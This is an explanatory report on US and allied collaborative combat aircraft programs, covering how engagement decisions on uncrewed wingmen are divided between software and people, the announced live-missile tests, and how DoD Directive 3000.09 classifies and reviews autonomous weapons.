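# Delegating engagement decisions to uncrewed wingmen in collaborative combat aircraft programs

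## What are collaborative combat aircraft, and what is an engagement decision?

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed combat jet that flies in a team with crewed aircraft. An older name is "loyal wingman". The US Air Force is buying two types, the FQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44A Fury from Anduril, and the US Navy has begun similar work. Many reports still use the prototypes' names, YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), the aircraft could be used for air-to-air and air-to-ground combat, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance. The controlling pilot is the person in a crewed aircraft who directs one or more CCAs. Officials often call this person the "quarterback", after the American football player who calls the plays.

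Two layers of software run a CCA. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who heads the Air Force's fighter acquisition, said that flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, while mission autonomy carries out tactics and tasks (Cantwell 2026, *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*). Mission autonomy therefore handles any part of a targeting decision that is delegated to the aircraft. The Air Force buys this software separately from the airframe. In June 2026, it announced a pool of six software vendors and said it would pick a main supplier for the first batch of aircraft by summer 2027 (*Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). It also wants to update the mission autonomy often. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit at Nellis Air Force Base works out how to use CCAs, said it hopes to fly, send in criticisms and have improved software the next day.

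### How a CCA differs from a remotely piloted drone and a cruise missile

The MQ-9 Reaper, the familiar armed drone, is operated remotely by a two-person crew. The Air Force's fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper*, lists a pilot who controls the aircraft and a second crew member who operates the sensors and guides the weapons. For most of a mission, both sit in the United States and work over a satellite link.

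A CCA has no crew flying it remotely. Anduril says nobody flies its YFQ-44A with a stick and throttle from somewhere else, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Completes First Semi-Autonomous Flight of CCA Prototype*. The aircraft follows a mission plan, manages its own controls and lands itself. A company spokesperson told Janes that on the first flight an operator pressed a button to launch the aircraft and then supervised. In the air, CCAs respond to what Air Force officers call intent-based commands, according to an Aerospace America (2026) report on a panel of people who work on the program. The operator states the desired result and the software works out the steps, so one person can manage several aircraft.

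A Reaper's crew aims and fires its missiles, so a human decision is already part of each launch. On a CCA, engineers have to build in a point at which the aircraft waits for a person to decide, and somebody has to settle how much the aircraft may do before and after that point.

An engagement decision is the decision to use a weapon against a particular target. A cruise missile flies itself, as a CCA does, but it is itself a weapon that does not come back, and people normally choose its target before launch. A CCA carries weapons, may bring them home unused, and can meet targets that nobody knew about at takeoff, so its engagement decision comes during the flight. DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) describes separate Air Force programs for CCAs, a successor to the Reaper, and a family of low-cost cruise missiles. The service expects to have tens of thousands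 of those missiles by 2030.

### Why the Air Force wants them

Officials justify CCAs mainly by their lower cost and the need for more aircraft. The Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because military aircraft cost so much to develop, buy and operate. Meanwhile, China has fielded long-range missiles and air defences that make control of the air harder to win. Officials put the price of a CCA at about a third of a crewed fighter's, though the exact figure is classified. Helfrich told reporters that the program was meeting or beating its target of roughly $30 million per aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force also expects to save on upkeep, since pilots could do much of their training with CCAs in simulation, without flying the real ones.

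In 2023 planners assumed two CCAs for each of about 500 advanced fighters, and the resulting total of 1,000 remains the eventual goal. The June 2026 contracts cover at least 150 by the end of the decade. Three months later Air Force Secretary Troy Meink spoke of having at least 500 in service by 2032, doing many of the jobs crewed fighters do now.

More aircraft can carry more missiles and give an enemy more targets. In the January 2025 edition of its brief, the Congressional Research Service quotes General Kenneth Wilsbach, now the Air Force's chief of staff, on an adversary who must keep deciding whether each new object is worth a missile. Army Recognition's *US Air Force to purchase 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2031* (2026) also cites pilot shortages and the losses that a long war with China would bring. A commander can send a CCA into airspace too dangerous for a crew. The Air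 Force calls this "risk-tolerant" in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*.

All of this assumes that CCAs need little attention from the pilot they accompany. The Air Force intends them to work with minimal direction, since a pilot who had to steer two extra jets and read their radars while flying a fighter would be worse off with them than without. The reasons for buying CCAs in large numbers are therefore also reasons for delegating a good deal to them. But they do not require the Air Force to delegate the decision to fire, because approving or refusing a shot takes far less attention than flying an aircraft. If the pilot keeps that decision, the CCA still takes over the work the pilot would otherwise have done before making it.

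### One engagement beyond visual range

Modern fighters often fight beyond visual range, at distances where neither pilot can see the other aircraft. Stillion (2015) studied more than 1,450 air-to-air victories since 1965 and concluded that better sensors, weapons and communications may have made extreme speed and agility less useful in air combat, and range and payload more useful. This is encouraging for designers of relatively cheap missile carriers. In November 2026, several CCAs flew in formation and practised beyond-visual-range tactics under Hivemind, Shield AI's mission autonomy software (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

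The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine (2018) divides an attack on a target that appears at short notice into five steps: find, fix, track, target and engage. Together with a final step, assess, these form the "kill chain", as The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* explains. The "target" step covers both choosing what to attack and getting permission to attack it. Separating these, and separating a missile's launch from its flight, gives eight steps for an air-to-air shot: detect, track, identify, choose, authorise, launch, guide and assess.

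Suppose a fighter pilot has two CCAs flying ahead, and four unknown aircraft approach. The radar's processor detects them by picking their echoes out of the background. Pilots don't do this by hand, even when flying without CCAs. The computer then joins successive echoes into a track, shown as a moving symbol with a position, speed and heading. With CCAs in the formation, some tracks may come entirely from a sensor on another aircraft. For those tracks, the pilot sees only what the CCA's software selects and sends over the data link, and has no separate view of that airspace.

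Identification is harder, and in crewed aviation it is seldom left to one machine or one person. Electronic interrogation can pick out friendly aircraft that reply with the right code, and a radar return can suggest an aircraft's type. Navy Flight Manuals' *AMRAAM (AIM-120) and Phoenix (AIM-54) Missile Employment*, a US Navy training text, requires a ground controller to confirm that the target is hostile before a simulated long-range shot. Another training text, *Air Combat Maneuvering*, warns students that they will very likely have to identify an enemy by eye before firing, whatever the range of their missiles. With no pilot aboard to look, an uncrewed aircraft would have to send a camera image to a person or rely on recognition software, in which case the software would supply the evidence that justifies the shot. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, an Air Force officer on the panel that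 Aerospace America covered, said that autonomy can help identify threats but that operators still confirm that they are hostile.

The next step is choosing among the four. A fighter's computer can already rank tracks by threat and show which are within missile range, and the pilot picks. With three friendly aircraft, the choice becomes an allocation problem of which aircraft should shoot at which target and which should save missiles. Mission autonomy can solve that faster than a busy pilot, which makes delegating this step very attractive.

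Authorising the attack is a different kind of step because measurement cannot settle it. Someone with the authority decides that force is permitted against this target under the rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and against whom forces may fire. The pilot of a crewed fighter may hold that authority or may have to wait for a controller to grant it. A CCA must receive release consent, a specific human permission to launch a weapon. The Air Force states that a human retains authority over weapons release. Major Trent McMullen, who leads a flight-test team at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, told the same panel that his team makes its software agents request permission even before simulated shots. This includes agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

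The launch that follows is largely automatic in any fighter. In one test, a YFQ-42 launched an AIM-120, the standard US long-range air-to-air missile, from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). Before release, the launching aircraft's fire-control system programs the missile's autopilot to fly close enough to the target for the missile's own radar to take over, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. In a crewed fighter, the pilot chooses when to launch and presses the button. A CCA could also fly itself into a good firing position and judge when it had reached it.

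In flight, the AIM-120 steers by inertial guidance, measuring its own motion, and receives corrections from the launching aircraft over a data link. Near the target, it switches on its radar and homes by itself. According to NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, a pilot can fire several missiles at several targets and then turn away while they guide themselves. Machines have thus handled the last seconds of such attacks for decades, after a human decided to engage. The missile works the same way when fired from a CCA, except that an uncrewed aircraft supplies the corrections.

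Finally, somebody has to assess whether the missile hit. A track that vanishes from the radar may mean that the target was destroyed or that it dived out of view. In a crewed fighter, the pilot makes this assessment and decides whether to fire again. If a CCA could make it and fire a second missile after a miss, the pilot's permission for the first shot would in effect also cover the second.

### Four things a person can delegate

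The eight steps show that "letting the aircraft decide" can mean at least four things, and they carry different risks.

The person keeps the most control over the decision when the software only proposes a target. The software marks one of the approaching aircraft as hostile and recommends a shot, which goes ahead only if the pilot agrees. The proposal still influences the pilot's decision, because the pilot is judging a target and evidence that the software selected, and may never learn of a track it left out.

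A pilot can also approve all four aircraft as targets and let the CCAs choose among them. The pilot still makes the decision to attack, but it depends on the CCAs correctly identifying which aircraft belong to the approved group. If a fifth aircraft joins the formation, or the software confuses two tracks as they cross, a CCA may fire at something the pilot never considered.

A pilot who delegates the moment of launch has already chosen a target aircraft and consented to an attack on it. The CCA then fires when the geometry is right, perhaps seconds or minutes later. In that time the target may turn for home, or a friendly aircraft may fly into the missile's path, so a person or software has to judge whether the pilot's consent is still sound.

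The largest decision to delegate is whether to attack at all. A commander would specify an area, a period and a type of target in advance. The aircraft would then determine whether a particular contact matched that description and, if it did, launch a missile without any person having considered that contact.

These can occur in any combination. A CCA might be free to choose when to launch a weapon but not which target to attack, or the reverse. Descriptions of the program are often too loose to tell which is meant. For example, Defense.info's *An Update on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) says that operators set "mission objectives and engagement parameters" and do not fly each aircraft by hand. If the parameters specify one hostile aircraft, the operators have delegated only the moment of launch, but if they consist of a box on a map and a list of enemy types, the operators have delegated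 the whole decision.

### In the loop and on the loop

Public debate mostly uses two coarser terms. A human "in the loop" must approve each engagement, while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. Both terms are informal, and US policy has its own definitions of autonomous weapons, but they do capture a real difference. If the person does nothing, the aircraft holds fire when the human is in the loop and goes ahead with the attack when the human is on the loop. A distracted pilot or a broken data link therefore has the same effect as approval when the human is only on the loop.

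The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not specify which task the person controls or supervises. When Anduril described the YFQ-44A's operator as "on the loop" but not in it, the company was talking about flying, and the same aircraft could still need a person's consent for every missile. Pilots also count as "in the loop" whether they study a track for a minute before approving an attack, tap "approve" on a recommendation two seconds old, or approve a group of four targets and leave the order and timing to the software.

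The Air Force's assurance that a human retains authority over weapons release could describe several quite different arrangements. It clearly covers a person approving a single shot at a single aircraft. An official could also stretch it to cover a commander who approved a list of target types before takeoff. There will probably be pressure to adopt the looser arrangements because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, future CCAs may respond to changes in a battle faster than their human operators can.

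How much the assurance is worth depends on who holds authority over targeting, over which targets, and for how long after they have given consent. It also depends on whether anyone would notice a fault in time to prevent harm. Some faults are obvious. In April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in California, and the type's test flights stopped for about six weeks before resuming with a software fix. By contrast, a CCA that labeled the wrong track "hostile" would keep flying normally, and the label would look the same on the pilot's display as a correct one.

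## What have armed uncrewed wingmen done so far, and who authorised the shots?

By December 2026, uncrewed fighter-type jets had fired air-to-air missiles in at least four announced tests, one in Türkiye, one in Australia and two in the United States. The Turkish and Australian missiles hit target drones, while both American missiles flew at computer-simulated targets. Boeing and the Royal Australian Air Force have explained fairly clearly who found the target and who authorised the shot in the Australian test. Much less is public about the other three shots.

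### The American programs

The US Air Force has ordered both of its first CCA types into production, but neither is in operational service. The first of the planned 500 or more should arrive around the end of the decade (Trevithick, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, 2026). As of July 2026, the service had not disclosed how many General Atomics and Anduril would each build (Breaking Defense, *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*, 2026). For fiscal year 2027, the Air Force requested roughly $1.4 billion to develop CCAs and nearly $1 billion to buy them.

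The FQ-42 has an internal weapons bay, while the FQ-44 carries missiles only under its wings. A bay helps an armed aircraft stay hard to see on radar, and Rogoway (2026) argues in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that this could decide whether it survives at the front of a battle. The two types make up Increment 1 of the program. Nine companies that the Air Force has not named hold early contracts for Increment 2, and their aircraft may differ considerably in appearance and cost.

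F-22 pilots will be the first to control the wingmen. The Air Force is also considering the F-16, the F-35A and two versions of the F-15 for the role, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). Pilots of the F-47, a crewed fighter still in development, should follow.

The Navy and the Marine Corps also have CCA programs. By December 2025 the Navy had chosen Boeing, Anduril, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics to draw up concepts for carrier-based CCAs, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025). Trevithick writes that the three services are coordinating closely on control systems so that their operators can pass control of a drone to one another during a mission. If they succeed, the person who consents to a missile shot may not belong to the service that owns the aircraft.

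### Australia: consent from a radar plane

Boeing's MQ-28A Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 missile on 8 December 2025 over the Woomera range in South Australia. It worked with a crewed F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and a crewed E-7A Wedgetail, a converted Boeing 737 whose crew monitor a large radar and direct other aircraft.

According to Boeing (2025), the three aircraft took off from separate places, and an operator on the Wedgetail took custody of the MQ-28, overseeing its safety and the engagement. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28 and supplied the sensors. Once the Super Hornet had identified and tracked the target, a Phoenix jet-powered drone, all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from the Wedgetail, fired, and destroyed the drone. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell gave a similar account, in which the target handoff also went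 through the Wedgetail.

A crewed fighter found and identified the target, and a person on another crewed aircraft approved the attack. The MQ-28's software then flew the aircraft to a firing position and carried out the launch. Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement", which overstates the software's role. The Aviationist concluded that other aircraft's sensors had probably aimed the weapon that the MQ-28 released.

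It is unclear whether the operator approved the launch as it happened or gave permission earlier and delegated the timing to the MQ-28. Boeing and the Australian government have not released the full control scheme or the chain of sensors used just before launch, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera*.

The trial also divided a job that American officials usually describe as one pilot's. The Super Hornet's crew were close to the MQ-28 and had the target on their sensors, but the Wedgetail's operator gave consent. This arrangement gives a second person the chance to catch a mistake, and the operator did not have to fly an aircraft while deciding. However, the operator relied at least partly on the Super Hornet's data, so if the fighter had misidentified the target, the error could have reached everyone in the formation.

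The day after the shot, the Australian government announced about A$1.4 billion to turn the MQ-28 from a test aircraft into an operational one, according to the Australian Defence Ministers' *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025). TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* reported that the money covers six operational aircraft and an enhanced prototype. Australia already had eight prototypes and had ordered at least three improved aircraft.

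### Türkiye: a target found by the aircraft itself

On 29 November 2025, nine days before the Australian shot, a Kizilelma hit a jet-powered target drone near Sinop on the Black Sea coast. The Turkish company Baykar builds the Kizilelma and calls it an unmanned fighter. The aircraft fired a Gökdoğan, a Turkish radar-guided missile for use beyond visual range. Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* reports that the aircraft detected the target with its own Murad 100-A radar.

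There is good evidence that Kizilelma's missile hit its target. A camera on the target drone recorded the missile arriving almost head-on, according to TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile*. The video Australia released does not show its missile striking, although Boeing and the Australian Department of Defence (2025) state that it destroyed the target drone.

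The human role in the Turkish test is much harder to reconstruct. Five F-16s flew with the Kizilelma, and Baykar's chairman, Selçuk Bayraktar, oversaw the scenario from the rear seat of one of them, according to Army Recognition. That does not establish that he approved the launch, and he is an executive of the manufacturer, not a military commander. Turkish Minute (2025) reported Baykar's statement that the aircraft "independently" employed its missile against a target outside the operator's line of sight. The statement does not explain what the operator did. "Independently" could mean that the Kizilelma used its own radar and needed no target data from other aircraft, or that the software chose when to fire.

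Accounts of the Kizilelma test differ on its date and the number of missiles. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, dates it to December, while Baykar and Yaylali date it to November. Trevithick also writes that the Kizilelma launched two missiles, one of them at a physical drone, while Army Recognition describes an aircraft carrying a single missile.

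Bayraktar also claimed that the Kizilelma was the "first and only" uncrewed platform to demonstrate air-to-air combat, but an American MQ-9 Reaper had shot down a target drone in November 2017 (European Security & Defence, 2025). Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) makes a narrower claim, that no unmanned fighter had previously destroyed a jet-powered target with a beyond-visual-range missile. Baykar has since flown two Kizilelmas in close formation under autonomous control, according to its *BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA STRIKES WITH SUPERSONIC MISSILE*.

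### The United States: two shots at digital targets

The Air Force announced the first missile shot by one of its own CCAs on 15 July 2026. Anduril's YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert, probably on 10 July, the date of the official photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026). A spokesperson said the missile was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). An inert missile normally has no explosive warhead, but this one's rocket motor clearly worked.

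Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, told Breaking Defense that the aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, the company's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired. General Wilsbach added that "it was tracking the target" but would not go into detail. Because the target was digital, the tracking must have relied on simulated data, not on echoes from a real aircraft.

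Officials described the operator's role in two ways that can seem contradictory. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Air Force's most important weapons programs, said that CCAs can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Shushnar's account fits both statements, since the operator chose one target and the aircraft did the rest. But "parameters" could again mean an area and a list of target types, and then the decision would hardly be left to a person alone.

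The Air Force has not said who the operator of the July shot was or where the operator was. The operator was probably on the ground, because pilots of crewed fighters did not begin controlling these aircraft in flight until the autumn. Anduril called the test a "beyond-line-of-sight strike", which may mean the operator was far from the aircraft, or only that the simulated target was far from it.

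General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November 2026, firing an AIM-120 at a digital target over the Navy's China Lake range in California. It was the first CCA to launch a weapon from an internal bay, according to D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*. Earlier flights with inert weapons had tested the aircraft's handling, its data link with the missile, and whether it carried out an operator's commands precisely. Rogoway does not name the operator who gave consent or a location, so these details are missing for both American shots.

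| Date | Aircraft and weapon | Target | What found the target | Who gave release consent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2025 | Kizilelma, Gökdoğan | Jet-powered drone, hit | The Kizilelma's own radar | Not stated | Yaylali |
| 8 December 2025 | MQ-28A, AIM-120 | Jet-powered drone, destroyed | F/A-18F Super Hornet | Operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail | Boeing |
| July 2026, probably the 10th | YFQ-44A, inert AIM-120 | Digital | Nothing to find: the software received a track | An unnamed operator, probably on the ground | Breaking Defense |
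| November 2026 | YFQ-42A, AIM-120 from internal bay | Digital | Nothing to find: the target was simulated | A human operator under Air Force policy, location not stated | D'Urso |

Only the Kizilelma detected a real target on its own, but the least is known about how its weapon release was authorised. Authorisation is best documented in Australia, where the uncrewed aircraft did not have to find a target.

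### A fighter pilot takes control

Neither Breaking Defense nor Rogoway mentions a crewed fighter taking part in the American shots. In separate flights, the Air Force has worked on pairing crewed fighters with drones. On 21 October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone, over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In February 2026 a YFQ-42A carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours (Military Times, 2026). Both CCA types flew alongside crewed fighters during the summer, but those fighters did not control them.

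In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. The Air Force, quoted by D'Urso, described the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who issued "high-level tactical directives" to a single aircraft. The YFQ-44A's software turned these into what the service called dynamic flight manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

This description is too general to show how the two divided an engagement decision. A "tactical directive" could be an order to fly to an area, follow a particular aircraft or attack it, and each leaves the software a different amount to decide. It is also unclear whether the simulated tasks included a shot and, if so, whether the software asked the pilot for consent first. A ground operator may have handled takeoff and landing or stood ready to take over. The flight showed that a fighter pilot can direct a CCA, but because nobody fired a real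 missile, it did not show that the pilot can authorise a live shot from the cockpit.

In September the Air Force was preparing to bring CCAs into Emerald Flag, their first large-scale exercise, as Trevithick reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (2026). The exercise was to give the service a new way to test how CCAs work with crewed aircraft. Unlike a flight with one pilot and one CCA, a large exercise could show whether two controllers might give an aircraft conflicting orders, or what happens to a request for consent that arrives while the pilot is busy, provided the organisers record who gave each order and which requests people refused. When CCAs practised beyond-visual-range tactics together in November, as Stassis reported, they tested cooperation among the uncrewed aircraft instead.

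### European, Russian and Chinese aircraft

European companies have so far shown flights and plans. BAE Systems presented its Brontanax concept at the Farnborough air show in July 2026. The company expects flight tests in 2027 and aims for service around 2030, according to Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)*. Brontanax has not flown, so it offers no evidence about how anyone would authorise its weapons. Airbus and the American company Kratos have completed the first European flight of the U740 Valkyrie, as Airforce Technology (2026) reported.

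Russia flew its large S-70 Okhotnik drone with a crewed Su-57 fighter in a staged demonstration in 2019. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down an S-70 over eastern Ukraine, apparently because the drone's operators had lost control of it. The shootdown is better evidence about control in war than the demonstration, since shooting down one's own aircraft is a last resort.

China displayed several uncrewed jets of this kind at its military parade in Beijing in September 2025, though those carried on trucks may have been models. Two months later its air force released footage of a GJ-11, a stealthy uncrewed attack aircraft, flying in formation with crewed J-20 and J-16D jets. Neither the parade nor the footage shows a missile shot or how Chinese commanders would approve one.

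### What staged shots cannot show about combat

Test teams have good reasons to start with simple shots. A missile can damage the aircraft that releases it, and a digital target lets engineers practise the whole sequence without putting another aircraft in the air. White said the July shot allowed the Air Force to check its computer models against actual data. The American tests are good evidence that a CCA can release a missile when an operator tells it to. The Turkish and Australian tests also show that such a missile can reach a real, moving target.

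These tests provide almost no evidence about whether a CCA can tell one aircraft from another in a crowded sky. On a closed range, everyone knows before takeoff what the target is and that no airliner or friendly fighter should be nearby. A digital target also looks exactly as its programmers intended. In combat, an enemy would jam radars and use decoys, and a friendly aircraft might fail to reply to an electronic interrogation.

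The operators also had an easier decision than a pilot would face, because they were attending to one uncrewed aircraft with one planned target, and no one was shooting at them. Trevithick reported that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that the service could overwhelm people with data once it connects everything.

A single success also does not rule out a high failure rate, since an aircraft whose missile shots failed half the time would still have an even chance of passing its only test. The four shots cannot be combined into a reliability figure, because they involved four types of aircraft with different software and control arrangements. Companies and air forces are also quicker to publicise hits than failures.

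Boeing and Anduril describe shots that a person approved. In such a test, a CCA that would have fired without approval would look the same as one that obeyed its operator. To tell them apart, a test team would have to give the aircraft a target and a good firing position, have the operator refuse or withdraw consent, and see whether the aircraft held fire.

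## What does US policy require before a machine may select a target?

The Air Force's promise that a person will decide on every CCA weapon release applies only to that program. The general US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which classifies weapons by whether a person or software selects the target. If software does, senior officials usually have to review the weapon before the military can develop it and again before the military can use it. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

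The Pentagon issued the original directive in 2012, and the current version took effect on 25 January 2023. It binds the military services and the commanders who use their weapons, but it is not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It covers guided missiles and armed aircraft but not unarmed aircraft. A CCA that carries only sensors is therefore not covered, even if a fighter pilot fires based on its data, but the fighter and its missile are.

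### Three categories of weapon

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is one whose operator can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

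The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and guide the missile. Of the eight steps in a shot beyond visual range, only choosing the target and authorising the attack require a person. The MQ-28A was probably working as a semi-autonomous weapon under the US definition in the Australian test, despite Boeing's use of the word "autonomous", because an operator had authorised an attack on one particular drone. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

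The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its designers intend, not on how well it works. Suppose a pilot selects an enemy fighter, but the CCA's software confuses two tracks and fires at an airliner. Under the directive, the CCA is still a semi-autonomous weapon, and the shot is an "unintended engagement". A weapon that often made such mistakes would stay in the category that senior officials scrutinize less.

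Homing missiles such as the AIM-120 can also count as semi-autonomous, although they find the target themselves in the last seconds. They qualify if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the missile's seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. In a crewed fighter, the pilot helps meet this condition by choosing when and from where to launch. If a CCA chooses when to launch, its software has to meet the condition instead.

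### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out.

The wording does not specify who exercises this judgment or when. A commander might study an area, conclude that only enemy aircraft will fly there, and activate an autonomous weapon for twenty minutes. That commander would have exercised judgment over the use of force without considering any individual target. The officials who review the weapon decide whether that level of judgment was "appropriate".

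The requirement for an "appropriate" level of human judgment is vague for a good reason, because some decisions allow more time than others. The crew of a ship under attack by dozens of missiles cannot approve each interception, while a pilot deciding whether to attack a distant aircraft may have time to think. A fixed rule would be too strict for the ship or too loose for the pilot. However, engineers cannot test whether a weapon meets a standard this vague, and people outside the Pentagon cannot easily check whether officials applied it well.

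The directive also requires controls to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Engagements must stay within the time, area and other limits the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or get further input from its operator. This is the closest the directive comes to a rule for lost communications.

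Directive 3000.09 does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, made the same point about the earlier version. Yet officials still cite the directive as if it required a human in the loop. In June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

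The official's statement misdescribes the directive, which sets out how weapons that select targets by themselves can be approved and exempts some of them from senior review if an operator merely supervises them. The official may have been describing military practice, or may have used "in the loop" to mean any human involvement.

The Air Force's own promise about CCAs is stricter than the directive. If the service dropped that promise, it could use the directive's procedure to seek approval for a CCA that selects its own targets.

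### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

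Before development, the officials check that the weapon allows for human judgment, that its engagements will stay within intended limits, and that its design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need evidence that trained operators can use the weapon as intended and that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Engineers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

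Formal development begins at an acquisition decision called Milestone B in the largest programs and after an early design review in others. "Fielding" means operational use and excludes tests and exercises, so the Air Force could try out an autonomous firing mode in an exercise such as Emerald Flag before the second review, but not in combat.

A working group supports the reviewers. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, told reporters that the senior reviewers would still make the decision, according to Breaking Defense.

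The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or overwhelming attacks by engaging materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

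These exemptions remove only the senior review. An exempt weapon must still go through testing and a legal review, and its design must still allow for human judgment.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. But a waiver leaves the general requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment in place.

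It is hard to tell how often officials use this process. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. Either no program had proposed a weapon that needed one, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. The title of DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) suggests that officials remained reluctant to discuss reviews after that year's update. In 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

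The Air Force could field a CCA as a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs no senior review, and later add an autonomous mode through a software update without changing the airframe. Under the directive, that update would require a new review unless an exemption applies, as would a substantial change to the algorithms, missions or targets of an autonomous weapon that officials have already approved. Commanders also need those officials' approval to use or modify a weapon in ways that go beyond its exemption.

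But the service that wants the update has to recognise that the update needs a review. The service submits the weapon to the senior officials, and the working group advises on whether a review is necessary only when asked. If engineers revise the mission autonomy every few days, as the unit at Nellis hopes, small changes could add up to a substantial one without any single update appearing to need a review.

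### Four permissions a pilot might give

The directive does not mention CCAs, but its definitions are enough to classify most of the permissions a controlling pilot might give one.

| What the person permits | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on one track | Semi-autonomous | No, if the CCA has no autonomous mode |
| An attack on one particular flight of enemy aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No, if the CCA has no autonomous mode |
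| An attack on any hostile aircraft in a given area | Autonomous | Yes, twice, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver |
| Self-defence by the CCA against whatever attacks it | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if a person can stop it | Probably not for shots at missiles and drones, but unclear for shots at crewed aircraft |

A pilot who consents to an attack on one track has selected an individual target. The CCA remains semi-autonomous even if it found and identified that target and chooses when to fire. The definition sets no minimum time for the pilot to consider the target and no minimum amount of evidence.

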